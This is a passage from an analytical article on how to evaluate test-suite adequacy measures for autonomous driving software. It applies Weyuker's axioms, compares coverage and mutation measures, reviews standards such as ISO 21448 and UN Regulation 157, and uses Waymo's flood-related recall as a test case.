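| Non-exhaustive applicability | At least one program has an adequate suite that omits some inputs | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Adding tests never makes an adequate suite inadequate | Yes |
| Inadequate empty set | A suite without tests is never adequate | Yes |
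| Antiextensionality | Some programs that compute the same thing need different suites | No |
| General multiple change | Some programs that differ only in constants or operators need different suites | Yes |
| Antidecomposition | A suite can be adequate for a program but not for one of its parts | Yes, for modular systems |
| Anticomposition | Tests can be adequate for each part but not for the parts together | Yes, for modular systems |

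Branch coverage violates applicability because some branches can never run. A tester who has reached 80% can't tell whether the remaining 20% needs more tests or is unreachable. Coverage measures for driving have the same problem when they count neurons that no real image activates or situations that never occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even unlimited data collection may not cover every driving situation.

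Monotonicity rules out some existing scores, since DeepCrime's mutation score and neural coverage can both fall when a tester adds valid images.

Weyuker also considered requiring the program to pass every test in an adequate suite, but showed that this conflicts with monotonicity. Suppose suite T is adequate and the program fails on some input t outside it. By monotonicity, T plus t is also adequate, but the new requirement rules this out because the program fails on t. Under both rules, only a program without errors could have an adequate suite. A learned driving model will almost certainly fail on some input, so a score for its test suite has to be separate from its pass rate.

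Antiextensionality suits driving less well than it suited Weyuker's criteria, which depend on how a program is written. Suppose three neurons in a layer have activations of 0, 4 and 10. Neuron coverage rescales these to 0, 0.4 and 1, so only one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.5. In many networks, an engineer could double the second neuron's activation and halve the weights on its outgoing connections without changing any output. The rescaled values would then be 0, 0.8 and 1, and two neurons would exceed the threshold. The car would drive exactly as before, with the same faults, so the suite's score shouldn't change.

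The general multiple change property does suit neural networks, because their weights are constants in a fixed structure. Two copies of DAVE-2 trained on different recordings have the same structure, but the one trained without snow may need more tests in snow.

Weyuker illustrates antidecomposition with a sorting routine that only ever receives sorted data, so tests of the whole program hardly test the routine. Similarly, drives behind a single car on a motorway barely test a detector's ability to find pedestrians in a crowd. Anticomposition is the reason to test the detector and the planner together even after testing each one separately. A single end-to-end network has no obvious parts to which these two axioms could apply.

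Weyuker deliberately ignored how often people use each feature. If only secretaries were expected to use a text formatter, she argued, testers should still test the features that programmers might use later. She allowed testers to write a restricted environment into the specification, which is roughly what an operational design domain does. But within that domain, ignoring frequency is hard to defend for cars, because a fault on everyday roads can injure more people than an equally serious fault on rarely used roads.

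The axioms can rule out a bad measure, but only experiments can show whether a measure predicts faults. The rule "any suite with at least 1,000 different images is adequate" satisfies the first four axioms, even though a suite can meet it with images of a single motorway. Weyuker's follow-up, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, added axioms to exclude more unsuitable rules.

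### Finding more faults

For driving systems, experiments on existing measures suggest ten criteria. The most basic is that a higher score should predict more distinct faults among suites of the same size. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) report that 52 of the 330 scenarios generated by a tool called DoppelTest ended in accidents. Only four of these were distinct, and the rest differed only in objects that didn't affect the car's driving. To check a measure, researchers can repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized suites, but count the causes of failure instead of the errors.

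The correlation should also hold on natural inputs, since cars mostly encounter these. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment with unaltered recordings, as long as they deliberately vary which faults each suite can reveal.

A good score also shouldn't depend on failures already found, because testers need it most when a suite has found none. They can check such a score by computing it for several suites before running the model on any of them, then seeing whether the higher-scoring suites reveal more faults.

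### Counting the faults that matter

The measure should give more weight to faults that cause more harm and that occur more often. If eᵢ is the number of failures that fault i causes per million drives and hᵢ the average harm per failure, the value of a suite is

W = Σ eᵢhᵢ over the faults it reveals / Σ eᵢhᵢ over all known faults.

Researchers could plant faults with known values of e and h and check whether suites with higher scores also have a higher W.

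Invalid tests should not raise a test suite's score. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. Other vehicles had caused 151 of them. A simple way to check a measure is to add a hundred scenarios in which no car could avoid a crash and see whether the score rises.

Tests can also be too easy. Suppose a car has to merge into a main road on which another car has priority, and both travel at the same speed. Li and colleagues show that if neither changes speed, they can collide only when

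|xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d,

where xₑ and xₐ are the two cars' distances from the merge point and d is the length of the danger zone on each side of it. With d at 5 metres, the distances must differ by no more than 10 metres. If a tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores all traffic will pass about 81% of the tests.

Tests that a car can pass without changing its speed shouldn't count as evidence that it can merge. Li and colleagues would discard such tests, but that goes too far for a general suite, because testing on a clear road is a good way to find a car that brakes for no reason.

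Test suites with higher scores should also reveal more driving faults in closed-loop testing. Researchers can check this by scoring suites offline and then running the same scenarios in closed loop.

### Working in practice

A measure should rank test suites in roughly the same order when a tester makes reasonable changes to the measure's settings or retrains the model from a different random start, even if the scores change. Researchers can check this by computing the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A correlation well below 0.9 would suggest that the ranking depends heavily on arbitrary choices.

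A measure could overstate what a suite covers if it gives credit for untested situations that seem easier than the tested ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems and found that most violated assumptions testers often make: that a car that passes a hard test would pass an easier one, and that a car that completes a manoeuvre could also complete it from any point along the way.

A score should be hard to raise without finding more faults. Neuron coverage does poorly by this standard, because *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage. To check a measure, one can let a search program raise the score as far as it can at a fixed suite size, and then count the faults the resulting suite finds.

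The score should also show testers which tests to add. Researchers could check this by giving one team a report of the gaps and another team no report, letting each team add 100 tests, and comparing the faults they find.

Finally, the labelling, simulation and calculation needed for the measure must not take too much time or money. A measure that takes three months to compute is of little use to a company that updates its software every few weeks.

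### How the existing measures compare

Unmarked entries are based on experiments. A dagger (†) marks entries that follow from a measure's definition or from argument, and a double dagger (‡) marks entries based on experiments that counted errors or failures instead of distinct faults. "Untested" means that no relevant experiment seems to have been published.

| Criterion | Neuron coverage | Surprise coverage | Adversarial success rate | Corruption score | Mutation score | Situation coverage | Area of failing tests |
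|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts distinct faults at equal size | No‡ | Partly‡ | Untested | Untested | Untested | Unclear | Yes‡ |
| Works on natural inputs | Unclear | Unclear | No† | No† | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| Needs no known failures | Yes† | Yes† | No† | No† | Yes† | Yes† | No† |
| Weights harm and exposure | No† | No† | No† | No† | Possible† | Possible† | No† |
| Discounts invalid inputs | No | Partly† | No | Partly† | Partly† | Only with an audit | No† |
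| Agrees with closed-loop outcomes | Untested | Untested | No | Unclear | Untested | Partly | Yes† |
| Is stable | No | No | No | No† | Partly† | Partly† | No† |
| Is hard to inflate | No | Untested | No† | No† | Untested | No | Untested |
| Shows what to add | No† | Partly† | Partly† | Partly† | Partly | Yes† | Partly† |
| Is affordable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes† | Partly† |

The table simplifies by grouping several versions of a measure in each column. For example, situation coverage gets "partly" for natural inputs because of manifold coverage and "partly" for closed-loop outcomes because of PhysCov, but no single version has passed both checks.

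### Conflicts between the criteria

Weighting by exposure can hide rare hazards. Suppose one fault causes harsh braking on one drive in 1,000, and another causes a collision with a pedestrian on one drive in a million. If harsh braking has a harm of 1 and the collision a harm of 10,000, the expected harm per million drives is 1,000 for the braking fault and 10,000 for the collision fault. If the collision instead has a harm of 500, the collision fault's expected harm falls to 500 and the braking fault ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse a collision is judged to be than harsh braking, which is a value judgement that experiments cannot settle.

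Exposure to rare events is also hard to estimate. After 1,000 drives without such a collision, a tester still can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, 3,000 times the true rate in this example. It is sensible to list hazards that every suite must include, however rare, and to apply exposure weights only to the rest.

Other criteria also conflict. A measure that shows testers exactly what to add is easier to inflate, because they can fill each gap with whichever test takes the least effort to create. Closed-loop runs make the score more relevant to driving but require far more resources than offline tests. A measure that does not use the model's internals is stable under retraining, but it may miss a weakness that the retraining introduced.

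Combining everything into one number hides these choices. Cui and colleagues report several numbers side by side, including coverage, valid failures, distinct kinds of failure and artefacts. One of them is

precision = valid failures / (valid failures + artefacts).

In one traffic-simulator experiment, selecting events for coverage alone gave a precision of 17/75, or 0.23, while the method proposed in the same study reached 1.00. Their coverage scores were nearly equal, so comparing those scores wouldn't have revealed the difference. Someone choosing between two suites may still need a single ranking, but its weights should be public, and a high total shouldn't make up for omitting a required hazard.

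### Practitioners and distance driven

In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, then asked some of them open-ended questions. Of this smaller group, 30.14% named the lack of comprehensive testing criteria as a problem, especially for whole systems and end-to-end models. Larger shares named the lack of varied corner cases (58.90%) and the gap between simulation and reality (50.68%).

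These figures come from a small group. The method description gives 27 follow-up participants, but the percentages fit 73 responses (22 of 73 is 30.14%). Researchers gave about 14 of those 22 responses, so perhaps eight came from industry. Liao and colleagues also favoured people with strong opinions when choosing follow-up participants. The answers are more useful as explanations than as an estimate of opinion in the industry. For example, one practitioner pointed out that a car can have a low collision rate in tests because it brakes hard and often, which may cause rear-end collisions.

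Companies often report distance driven, but a car can follow another along a motorway for a long way without facing a difficult decision. Li and colleagues criticise this measure and argue that what matters is how many conflicts with other road users the car met and how it handled them. They cite an estimate that demonstrating safety by distance alone would take over 11 billion miles.

Simulated distance is an even weaker measure. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that simulated distance "has no technical value" unless the manufacturer explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes one attempt to convert between them, which estimates the distance an average scenario covers and makes cautious assumptions about how much scenarios overlap.

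Distance driven is a poor guide to which faults a test suite would reveal, and a company can increase it simply by driving more on easy roads. Random real-world driving is still useful, however, for estimating how often a car fails.

### What standards and regulators ask for

None of the main standards or UN rules appears to require a particular measure of test effectiveness or a minimum score for a test suite. They mostly call for manufacturers to justify their own evidence.

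ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and calls for developers to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers set and justify the acceptance criteria and validation targets. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components and their data. It calls for evidence that a component meets its safety requirements, but sets no universal pass mark for coverage.

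UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a case concerns whether a single system is acceptable. The standard also requires developers to monitor indicators that could show their claims are wrong, but lets them set the limits.

UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, includes guidance for judging whether a car could have avoided a collision when another vehicle cuts in. The guidance includes a model of a careful driver, with a reaction delay of 0.75 seconds and braking of up to 0.774 g. This model sets a threshold for the car rather than the test suite, so a car could meet it in both a suite with one easy cut-in and a suite with a thousand varied ones. The UN's broader rules for automated driving systems, which negotiators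 scheduled for a vote in June 2026, combine a safety case with audits, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in service.

This flexibility is understandable, because a mandatory coverage score could push companies towards a measure that doesn't help find faults. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the measure that makes its own suite look best. A regulator could reduce this risk without prescribing a measure by requiring companies to show that their chosen score has predicted faults in the past.

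### Checking a measure against an escaped fault

Recalls provide such a test because they identify faults that got through testing. In spring 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could drive into flooded roads. According to an 11 May letter from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* (2026), the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still let it enter standing water on higher-speed roads. On 20 April, an empty car had entered a flooded lane in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) adds that the road had a 40 mph limit and that regulators estimated the defect rate at 100%, presumably because the cars shared the faulty software.

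To use this fault as a check, Waymo would need the test suite and scores from before the incident. It could then proceed in four steps.

1. Describe the fault as a condition and a required response: untraversable water on a faster road, and a car that must stop before reaching it.
2. Reconstruct the scenario and confirm that the old software fails.
3. Find out whether the old suite contained such a test, and whether the measure had shown its absence as a gap.
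4. Add flood scenarios in place of the same number of ordinary ones and see whether the score rises.

Several measures might fail this check. A detection test would record a success because the software recognised the water. Tests could fill every cell of a grid that covers heavy rain and 40 mph roads without including a flooded lane. Even a closed-loop test would miss the fault if its oracle recorded only collisions.

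Random driving would probably have missed the fault too. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports an earlier incident in San Antonio on 4 April and says Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. Two incidents in about two million trips suggest a rate near one in a million, though the rate may be higher because cameras in Austin recorded other cars entering a flooded street. At one in a million, 1,000 random drives would have had about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

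Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather restrictions and update its maps. This reduces exposure to floods but leaves the fault in the software. A score weighted by exposure would therefore give the fault less weight, even though the fault could matter as much as before if Waymo relaxed the restrictions.

One recall can't validate a measure. If the measure had marked 30% of all conditions as under-tested, a fault would fall under one of them by chance 30% of the time. Five independent faults would all do so only 0.24% of the time, which would be much better evidence. Testers would have to settle the list of conditions before looking at the recalls. Otherwise, they could add a condition such as "flooded road" after seeing it in a recall.

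They would also have to avoid counting the same fault twice. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes a June recall after at least 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports another recall in November after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. If both recalls have the same cause, the check should count them as one fault.
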